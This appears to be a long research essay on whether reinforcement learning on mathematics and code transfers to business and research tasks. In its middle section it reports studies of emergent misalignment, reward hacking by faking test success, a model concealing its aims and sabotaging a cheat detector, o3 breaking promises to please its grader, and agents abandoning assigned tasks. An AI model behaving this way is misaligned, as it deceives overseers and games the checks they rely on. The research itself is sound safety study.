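OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems, as 98%. Its results elsewhere are much less impressive:

| Work | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 98% |
| Running a vending machine | First among models, with about a quarter of what a good strategy would earn |
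| Freelance projects | As good as a professional's work about 21% of the time |
| Epoch AI's own work | About 65% of the marking criteria |
| Matching SDPO | Best of the models tested, but below the original and probably from memory |

The percentages can't be compared directly because the scales are different. But most professional mathematicians could not solve many of the FrontierMath problems, while the freelance projects are ordinary paid work. The writer Ethan Mollick calls this kind of profile "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a phrase that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes about Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

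Mathematical skill does not carry over fully to business and research, or models would not have a gap in performance between them. Partial transfer is harder to rule out, because nobody knows how well Astra would run a vending machine without training on mathematics. A smaller gap wouldn't prove transfer from mathematics, because laboratories now also train models on office and business tasks. Controlled training on office work has improved programming, so skills may transfer in either direction.

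The timing of the gains somewhat supports the uneven training explanation. Laboratories announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, yet three months later the best agent matched professionals on only 2.5% of freelance projects. Missing tools may explain some of that delay, and the Olympiad models were not in the freelance test. Even so, if freelance work required mostly mathematical reasoning, agents should have done better in 2025. Scores rose later, as developers put more effort into this kind of work.

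TasteVal offers better evidence for transfer. Jaffe and Sherburn think that laboratories may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments well, so models could have acquired this skill as a by-product of general progress. However, the tasks are close to programming, and Opus 5.5, which is good at them, did no better at running a business than the older Opus 5. It finished its year with the vending machine with about $9,200, compared with about $11,200 for Opus 5, although balances vary enough between runs that the two models may be equal.

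Uneven training and weak transfer are also related. Developers can train a model directly on work that a program or a judge can score quickly. A research question or a business idea may take years to prove right or wrong, so there is much less to train on, and a model has to get most of its skill at choosing them from training on something else. These choices are therefore a good test of transfer from mathematics and code. So far the evidence consists of fifteen businesses that are losing money and near-chance scores on 92 pairs of proposals. Both tests are small, but neither shows any sign of the ability that the same models have in mathematics.

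## Narrow training that changes what a model aims at

A model that cannot yet pick a good business or research project may still develop aims that nobody gave it. On Thorndike's theory, training a skill helps with other tasks only to the extent that they share components with the trained one. A model with a new motive, however, can act on it using skills it already has. Pretraining includes text from fraudsters and fictional villains, so a model can already produce lies about almost any subject. Training that makes it slightly more willing to lie could affect its answers on all those subjects without improving any ability. In Ruediger's study, a weak human precedent, schoolchildren seemed to carry neatness into other subjects when teachers presented it as an ideal.

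### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. For example, a function might copy a file as requested but also let anyone alter the copy.

The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave a bored user dangerous advice, and lied about facts. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. The version *Nature* published in January 2026 reported rates of up to 50%, depending on the model.

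Betley and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on secure code. It stayed well behaved, so practice at programming does not have this effect by itself. Another copy learned from the same insecure code as before, but in its training examples the user asked for insecure code, for instance to show a computer security class what to avoid. That copy almost never gave misaligned answers either, so the change in the model's aims depended on why the assistant was writing the code.

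The leading explanation is that the model learns which kind of character it is playing. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant is malicious, and a malicious programmer is twice as likely as an honest one to write code with a hidden security flaw. Ten examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes malice about as likely as honesty. If a teacher has asked for the insecure code, an honest programmer is just as likely to write it, so the examples leave the odds unchanged. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but the comparison explains why the request matters and why the effect reaches subjects that weren't in the examples.

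Researchers at OpenAI found some direct support for this explanation in June 2025. They identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the misalignment. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes motivations in similar terms, as high-level features that a model uses to simulate personas, without suggesting that the model feels desires.

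Good traits can spread in the same way. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, in fields including health and education. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behavior, including some in fields outside their training.

### Learning to cheat on coding tests

Betley and colleagues trained their model to imitate examples chosen for their flaws. A November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues is closer to ordinary verifiable-reward training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, picking tasks where the cheats would work. One cheat makes the program exit early with the signal for success, so the checker records a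 pass even though the tests never ran.

The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave much worse on tests of other bad behavior. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about how to hide its real aims behind a friendly reply. When they gave it work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Nobody had trained it to do either. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

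MacDiarmid and colleagues found three ways to prevent this:

- Stopping the model from cheating in the first place.
- Using a wider variety of situations in its safety training.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which they call inoculation prompting.

Inoculation prompting reduced the other misbehavior by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts. This matches the insecure-code experiment, where a legitimate request for insecure code also prevented wider misbehavior. A model trained with inoculation can still generalize badly.

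The study shows that reinforcement learning on code can change a model's aims, but only when it rewards cheating. The researchers also made cheating more likely by describing the cheats beforehand. Models can find loopholes without that help. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested four kinds of loophole, including one that let a model tamper with its own reward, and found that models often learned to exploit them without being told to. Developers therefore need to know how often their own checkers reward the wrong behavior.

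### Siding with the grader

Cheating is an action, while reward seeking is a reason for acting, and a model can have either without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Doesn't think about the grader | Works out what the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the designers intended | Solves a coding task in the ordinary way | Decides not to rig the tests because a grader would probably notice |
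| Earns reward in an unintended way | The boat in a racing game that spins in circles | Rigs the tests because that would earn more |

The two models in the top row behave identically, so watching them at work doesn't reveal which is the reward seeker. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. Their method has three steps:

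1. They write fake documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority wants the opposite. The other authority is the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

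They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, but a capable model may suspect a test and act accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, defines the result as:

grader gap = how often the model does X when the grader likes X − how often it does X when the grader dislikes X

A model that aims only to satisfy the other authority would have a negative gap, because that authority's wishes are always the opposite of the grader's.

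The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without it. These are the percentages of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
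|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke promises at about the same rate before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it that behavior. They could make it keep promises, but only by convincing it that the grader rewarded honesty. OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty in the first column too, but that had little effect on the late version.

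The same trend appeared in coding style, such as whether to write a loop in its long or short form. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model followed the grader more, while gaps between the other authorities stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The researchers also tested a model that others had trained to cheat, and the result supports their method. Its average gap on one style feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

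Reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable way to find reward seeking. In tests designed to bring it out, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%, so in some transcripts they acted to please the grader without mentioning it.

The main weakness is that the trend comes from a single run at one company. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with public versions from before and after its verifiable-reward training. Both results could be right, since Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, but the failed replication shows that verifiable rewards do not always produce a reward seeker. The o3 experiment also compares different amounts of training, so it can't show whether mathematics, code or something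 else in the run caused the trend.

### How an unrewarded trait can grow

Making the model care about graders was not a stated aim of the o3 run. In animal breeding, too, a trait can spread without anyone selecting for it. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology describes the same process in language models. George Price published it in 1970 to track how selection changes the average value of a trait. For a model, the members of the population are its possible answers, and each update makes some more probable and others less. The weight ω is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and s is the amount of the trait in the answer. Then:

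change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

The first term is the covariance between the weight and the trait. It is positive when the answers that training favors have more of the trait than the others. The second term covers changes in the trait within a given answer. It is zero for any trait that is visible in the text, such as mentioning the grader, because the text of a given answer doesn't change.

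Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and considers what the grader wants in 20% of them. The reward depends only on correctness, and one update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8:

| Answer | Share before | Weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the grader, correct | 15% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Considers the grader, wrong | 5% | 0.8 | 4% |
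| Doesn't, correct | 35% | 1.2 | 42% |
| Doesn't, wrong | 45% | 0.8 | 36% |

The share of answers that consider the grader rises from 20% to 22%, and the covariance is 0.22 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.02. The checker did not test for this trait. The trait's share grew because it was more common among correct answers than among wrong ones, whether or not it helped make answers correct.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model, with half a billion parameters, that was learning arithmetic from multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the researchers varied how often the hint was right. The reward depended only on the correct answer. After 100 updates, some of the models had learned to follow the hints even when they were wrong:

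| Hints that were right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so following a hint helps only if the hint is right more often than that. Models developed the habit of deferring to the user only when hints met this condition. Following a good hint earns reward directly, so the habit was not purely a side effect like the foxes' floppy ears. Luck also played a part, since some models learned to defer and others did not, even with the same hints.

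The Price equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in all these runs. Because the equation is true by definition, a good match mostly shows that the sampling was accurate. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way of accounting for past changes rather than a forecast.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) goes further and tries to predict how behaviors will grow during reinforcement learning. If a behavior appears in a share π of attempts, and its rewards are g standard deviations above those of other attempts in the group, the report's approximation is:

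growth rate of the log-odds = 2 × learning constant × g × π × (1 − π)

The log-odds are the logarithm of π/(1 − π). The factor π is there because training can reinforce only what the model does, and the factor 1 − π is there because a behavior gets no relative advantage once every attempt includes it. With equal values of g, a behavior that starts in 1% of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A model's habits before reinforcement learning may therefore help explain why o3 and Olmo turned out differently.

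### Why varied training might favor reward seeking

These equations don't explain why considering the grader should go with success. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, offers a reason based on variety. In its toy model, every attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a local skill, meaning habits that work in that environment. The expected reward in each environment is:

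p × success with reward seeking + (1 − p) × success with local skill

Here p is the chance that the model reasons about reward. Each approach improves with practice, and the one that earns more reward becomes more common. What the model learns in one environment can also carry over to others.

Training in more environments can give reward seeking more practice relative to each local skill. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer runs 100,000 attempts in total, split evenly across environments, and the model starts out reasoning about reward in 1% of them. Suppose also that reasoning about graders carries over perfectly from one environment to the next and local skills don't carry over at all. With 10 environments, each local skill gets about 9,900 attempts and reward seeking gets 1,000. With 1,000 environments, each local skill gets only 99 attempts, while reward seeking still gets 1,000,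 about ten times as many.

The post's simulations are consistent with this. The rarer reward seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to win out, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The simulations assume that reward seeking gives some advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, such as that improving at the task in one way never helps with the other.

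In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues made this kind of reasoning more formal in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward seeking.

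A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also works in many environments but isn't reward seeking. Training in varied environments should favor any general strategy, including careful planning and honest checking. Reward seeking has a special advantage only where the grader's score can differ from success at the task. If a checker accepts all and only correct answers, a model gains nothing by working out what the checker will accept instead of what the answer is. Mathematics problems with exact answers come close to this, but coding tasks often don't because many have weak tests. So training on code in many loosely tested environments seems more likely to produce reward seekers than training on mathematics.

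A perfect checker would not remove reward seeking either, because a reward seeker and an honest model would earn the same reward. Variety seems to make skills transfer, in games and in human lessons, so a developer who widens the training to get broader skills may also make reward seeking more likely. The o3 results are compatible with van der Weij and colleagues' prediction but don't test it, because the results come from comparing early and late stages of one run. A proper test would hold the amount of training constant and vary only the number of environments.

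### Habits, personas and long-term goals

A model's motives can change without it gaining a long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a pattern that favors actions the model expects to lead to some result, and that result can be as trivial as closing every bracket in a piece of code. The simplest form of reward seeking is also short-sighted. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that a classic reward seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning the task it is working on. Such a model has no use for money or influence that would arrive after the episode ends.

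Emergent misalignment is even harder to describe as a goal, because it looks more like an inconsistent imitation of a villain than the pursuit of a plan. Betley and colleagues' model answered most questions normally, but it wrote in one conversation that AI should rule humanity and in another gave harmful advice for no apparent purpose.

So the objection is correct about what these experiments have found. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the misbehavior of current models "still somewhat incoherent", though it argues that the misbehavior increasingly resembles a drive to score well. But a short-term motive can lead a model into long and harmful projects. In August 2026, METR reported that a large group of OpenAI's agents had left their assigned task in a security test, apparently in most cases to learn how the test would score them.

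Short-term and longer-term motives are also hard to tell apart. A model might please its grader because it wants the reward, or because it wants to avoid retraining until it can pursue something else. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both, and the two models would behave alike as long as the grader had power over them. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that the reward-seeking model is much less dangerous, because its aims are probably more limited in scope and time.

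Researchers could try to distinguish reward seeking from a long-term goal by making the model choose between a higher score now and something that matters only after the episode, such as preserving a file that later copies of it will read. A simple reward seeker would choose the higher score. If models chose to preserve the file more often after training on mathematics and code than before, that would be much stronger evidence of a long-term goal than a broken promise or a hostile answer.

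## Why language models might transfer more than people, or less

Most research on human learners counts against broad far transfer. But a language model practises far more than any person, often on a wider range of tasks, and it starts that practice having already learned from a large share of what people have written. Each of these differences could make transfer stronger or weaker in models than in people.

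### Amount and breadth of training

The English schoolchildren had about 30 hours of chess lessons, while R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training. At ten minutes an answer, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 400 years to write that many. If human courses produce little far transfer only because they are short, training on this scale could produce much more.

Chess Grandmasters have practised chess for thousands of hours, yet those in Bühren and Frank's guessing game played much like everyone else. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may likewise have learned mostly about mathematics problems.

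Breadth of training is a better reason to expect transfer. Chess lessons teach one game, but a developer can train the same model on mathematics, programming, office work and games. Varied training helps human learners, and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved at general tool use only when its training covered a wide range of tasks.

The closest human equivalent to a language model's broad training is ordinary schooling, which raises IQ scores, probably by teaching many particular skills. A model with very broad training could likewise look like a general strategist because it has learned many particular skills. Its developers would also have few tasks for testing far transfer, because most would resemble something in the training.

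### Skills the base model already has

A beginner at chess has to build the skill through practice. A base model has already been trained on proofs, business plans and accounts of negotiations, so further training may only need to elicit what it has learned. This could have very broad effects, because a habit such as checking an answer would apply at once to every subject in the model's training data. But elicitation cannot supply a skill that the model never learned, so how far models can transfer depends partly on whether reinforcement learning can also teach new skills.

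Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that it does not. They compared trained models with their base models on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

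Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one of them 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Training raises the 10% to 80% but reduces the 2% to zero. The average over the two problems is then:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 4 | 21% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve a problem that the trained model can't.

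Yue and colleagues found this crossover on every benchmark they tried, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one raised its pass@k well above the base model's.

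Later experiments have found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) covers 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training, but the base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised another model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, a drop of only about one problem in 30.

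### Replies to the pass@k argument

One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would hit the right answer to a given problem at least once about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) points out that base models can also reach right answers through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess will almost never pass every test.

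A more serious objection is that pass@k measures only the net change. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight of its initial attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Much of the usual decline may therefore come from continuing to train on problems the model already solves.

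Standard training still has trouble extending a model to new problems, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this happens on the problems that most need a new way of reasoning, and proposes a curriculum as the remedy.

Longer training sometimes overcomes this obstacle. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models working on artificial programming puzzles and a simulation of bouncing balls made little progress for a long time, then improved suddenly, which suggests they had found a new procedure. One run later collapsed when training continued. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy seemed to have levelled off, but 2,000 more steps raised it from 30.0% to 40.8%.

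The results for agents are also more favourable. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training let models combine several uses of a tool to complete tasks that the base model could not. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. The base model might have caught up with more attempts, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed far more than sixteen to do so.

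For long jobs, though, the distinction between bringing out an ability and adding one matters less, because making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can let it finish jobs it almost never could before. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 98%. The trained model will finish about 36% of these jobs without an error. The base model will finish about one in 70,000, and has less than a 0.5% chance of succeeding even once in 256 attempts.

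### Combining skills

Reinforcement learning might also create new skills by combining ones a model already has. Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested this in 2025 with made-up functions. Their model first learned functions f and g separately, and reinforcement learning then taught it to work out f(g(x)), a combination it had never seen. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Reinforcement learning extended the skill of combining steps to longer problems if the model had already seen short examples of combined steps, but produced no improvement otherwise.

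Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile the two. What training can do depends on whether the model has the separate skills and whether it ever happens to combine them correctly:

| State of the base model | What reinforcement learning can do |
|---|---|
| Has the skills and sometimes produces a full solution | Make full solutions more common |
| Has the skills but rarely or never combines them | Teach the combination, if some attempts succeed |
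| Lacks some of the skills | Very little until other training supplies them |

In Qu's experiments, small models sometimes learned nothing even though they could reliably carry out every step, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start learning.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models could reuse parts of solutions in larger versions of an arithmetic puzzle and in arrangements they had not practised. Models transfer less to problems that are less similar to their training. In *OMEGA* (2025), training greatly improved performance on separate mathematical skills but helped only slightly on problems that combined them, and scores stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement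 Learning Post-Training* (2026) found only small gains when a harder task required a skill missing from the training.

A model that has read about pricing, stock control and haggling may have most of the separate skills for running a shop. Mathematics training gives it practice at combining steps, but not at combining those skills.

### Rewards at random

Some language models improve at mathematics when their answers are marked almost at random, though nobody would expect a pupil to learn algebra that way. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

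| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in the answer (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The coin-toss run serves as an active control group. The model practised on the same problems by the same method, but its rewards did not depend on whether its answers were right. Correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

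The result depends heavily on the model. Random rewards usually did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped Llama on only two kinds of logic task. Even for Qwen, correct rewards were clearly better on the 2025 AIME, which was too recent to be in its pretraining data. Many of the small-model experiments on transfer also used Qwen, so they need a random-reward control.

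Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right about 61% of the time, and answers without code about 28%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 96%. If the accuracy of each type stayed the same, this increase alone would add about 10 percentage points, or nearly half the gain. Without this training, making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python added 15 points.

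They suggest that random rewards strengthen common habits because of clipping, one of the limits on the size of each update. Suppose clipping stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20% in one update. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise only to 1.2%. A token at 90% would reach its limit only at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising. Over many random updates, clipping holds back rare choices more than common ones.

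Other researchers suspect that the model had memorised the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model reconstructed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training produces the gains by activating shortcuts to memorised answers.

Memorised tests cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got similar gains on newly generated problems. They trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its pretraining. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards, and later ones improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. Once pretraining had moved on to more carefully chosen material, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains. Two versions that started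 at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so a model's starting score is a poor guide to what training can bring out of it.

Random rewards don't reliably bring it out. In one of Mao and colleagues' comparisons, a run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but 16 such runs gained only 4.5 points on average. Anyone using random rewards as a control would need to repeat the training many times.

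An easier control is to score the same answers twice, using different scoring programs. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, did this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from before and after training, nearly all of it on mathematics. Scoring programs copied from public code showed an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Some of these programs look for the answer in a box, where the trained models had learned to put it. With a program that reads a stated answer wherever it appears, the gain was 4.0 points, so about 82% of the apparent transfer was a change of format. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained differently, almost none of the apparent transfer was due to format, so the same correction can't be applied to every model.

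### A small change in the weights

The change that reinforcement learning makes inside a model is also surprisingly simple. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted each matrix as it was before reinforcement learning from the same matrix afterwards. They split the difference into pieces, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, one piece takes 8,000 numbers to describe, while the full matrix has 16 million.

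They kept only the largest piece of the change to each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the base model. The result was, on average, about 99% as accurate as the fully trained model. Models trained by imitation needed many more pieces.

A model that keeps 99% of the trained model's accuracy keeps slightly less than 99% of the improvement from training. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, such a model scores 79.2%, which is 96% of the gain. The change is also close to one-dimensional only within each matrix. A model has many matrices, so training changes it along more than one dimension.

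Training also changes little of what the model writes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to AIME problems, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35%.

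These results fit the elicitation view well. A simple change could be enough to make a model use habits it already has, and the effect could spread to many subjects. The results don't prove that training adds nothing, because a few choices can redirect everything that follows. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) provides more direct evidence, finding that training changed a model's output without reshaping how the network represents arithmetic errors.

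### Four habits as shared elements

If the training does strengthen general habits, Thorndike's theory requires a list of them. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues proposed four in 2025, and the arithmetic puzzle Countdown illustrates them all. Suppose a player has to make 94 from the numbers 4, 6 and 25:

| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Verification | Work out 25 × 4 − 6 and check that it equals 94 |
| Backtracking | Try 25 × 6, see that 150 is too large, and start again |
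| Setting subgoals | Aim for 100 first |
| Backward chaining | Start from 94 and notice that adding 6 gives 100 |

Models that lacked these habits improved less from the same reinforcement learning. Training them first on text rich in the habits helped a great deal, even when the worked examples ended in wrong answers, so the habits seem to matter more than correct answers. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found signs of such reasoning in a base model before reinforcement learning, and training made them more frequent.

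All four habits would be useful in a business. A shopkeeper can check an invoice, drop a product that isn't selling, or work backward from the rent to the sales needed each week. The habits are good candidates for elements that mathematics shares with planning and with persistence over long tasks. But a Countdown player can use all four without thinking about anyone else or choosing a goal, because the game supplies the target. If these habits are most of what transfers, mathematics training should do little to improve a model's ability to anticipate rivals or choose goals.

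Models may have an advantage over people in transferring what they learn. Many people who had read the story of the general and the fortress did not think to apply it to the tumour problem. A model that starts checking its work in most of its answers doesn't need to notice that two problems are alike. But because the habit is automatic, it can also do harm where it doesn't fit, as when models wrote "Wait" and "Hmm" in a resignation email.

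### What would count against each position

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. He expects a student who does well after 100 hours of practice to have a better career.

Sutskever's comparison has the same flaw as the old case for Latin. Somebody who does well after 100 hours of practice is probably more talented, so their better career doesn't show that the other person's extra 9,900 hours did any harm. A fairer test would train copies of one model on increasing amounts of contest programming. If the copy with the most practice also improved the most at unfamiliar work, such as running a shop, that would count against his view.

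David Silver and three colleagues took a more optimistic view of reinforcement learning in *Reward is enough* (2021). They argued that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, planning, social intelligence and other abilities. A squirrel that seeks food, for example, has to recognise nuts, climb trees and remember where it buried its supplies. In this argument, the abilities an agent learns depend largely on what its environment requires. A mathematics problem has no rival to anticipate, so a reward for correct answers gives a model no incentive to learn to anticipate one. The thesis therefore supports training on rich tasks more than it supports expecting mathematics to transfer. It would be weakened if agents trained for a long time in a market that rewarded bargaining and never learned to bargain, while similar agents learned it easily from examples.

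Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that pretraining ties a model's reasoning to familiar material. They asked models to write very simple programs in two obscure programming languages, Brainf**k and Befunge, and gave them the rules and examples in the prompt. Average accuracy was 12% in Brainf**k and 29% in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reinforcement learning, did much better than the others in Brainf**k, but it could sort five items only 1% of the time. In Befunge, it was no better than GPT-4o at printing short words, and neither model could write a program for factorials.

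Han and colleagues propose teaching models to reason by reinforcement learning from the start. In small-board Go, a program trained this way won 66% of its games against one that imitated human experts before reinforcement learning. It won 92% when the other program had to stay closer to what it had learned from humans. But Go has a small, fixed set of moves, and Han and colleagues accept that learning language from scratch this way is not yet practical. Their programming tests used models from 2024. If current models can read the manual for a newly invented programming language and write working programs in it, that would count against the claim that models' reasoning is tied to languages they know.

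In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel became more optimistic about the pace of AI progress, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicts that AI will equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument doesn't need mathematical skill to transfer by itself, since AI researchers as good as the best humans could develop the missing skills directly. It would count against his forecast if a model kept improving at mathematics for another two years while its choice of research projects stayed close to chance.

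Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate later that month, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. An early explosion would not refute his forecast, since he gives it a 20% chance. AI systems taking over whole occupations within a few years, including the parts nobody had trained them to do, would be stronger evidence against the 2040 date.

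People on AI forums often argue that agency at chess is different from agency in the world, because computers have long been superhuman at chess without becoming superhuman at acting in the physical world. One reply is that these computers lack only knowledge of how the world works. A chess program can calculate exactly what each move will do, while a program running a shop has to estimate the effects of a price change. On this view, planning learned in games could become useful elsewhere once a model can predict the results of its actions well enough. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a language model only on games and another for as long on ordinary conversation, then have each run a shop for a year. A clear and repeatable win for the game-trained copy would count against the forum argument.
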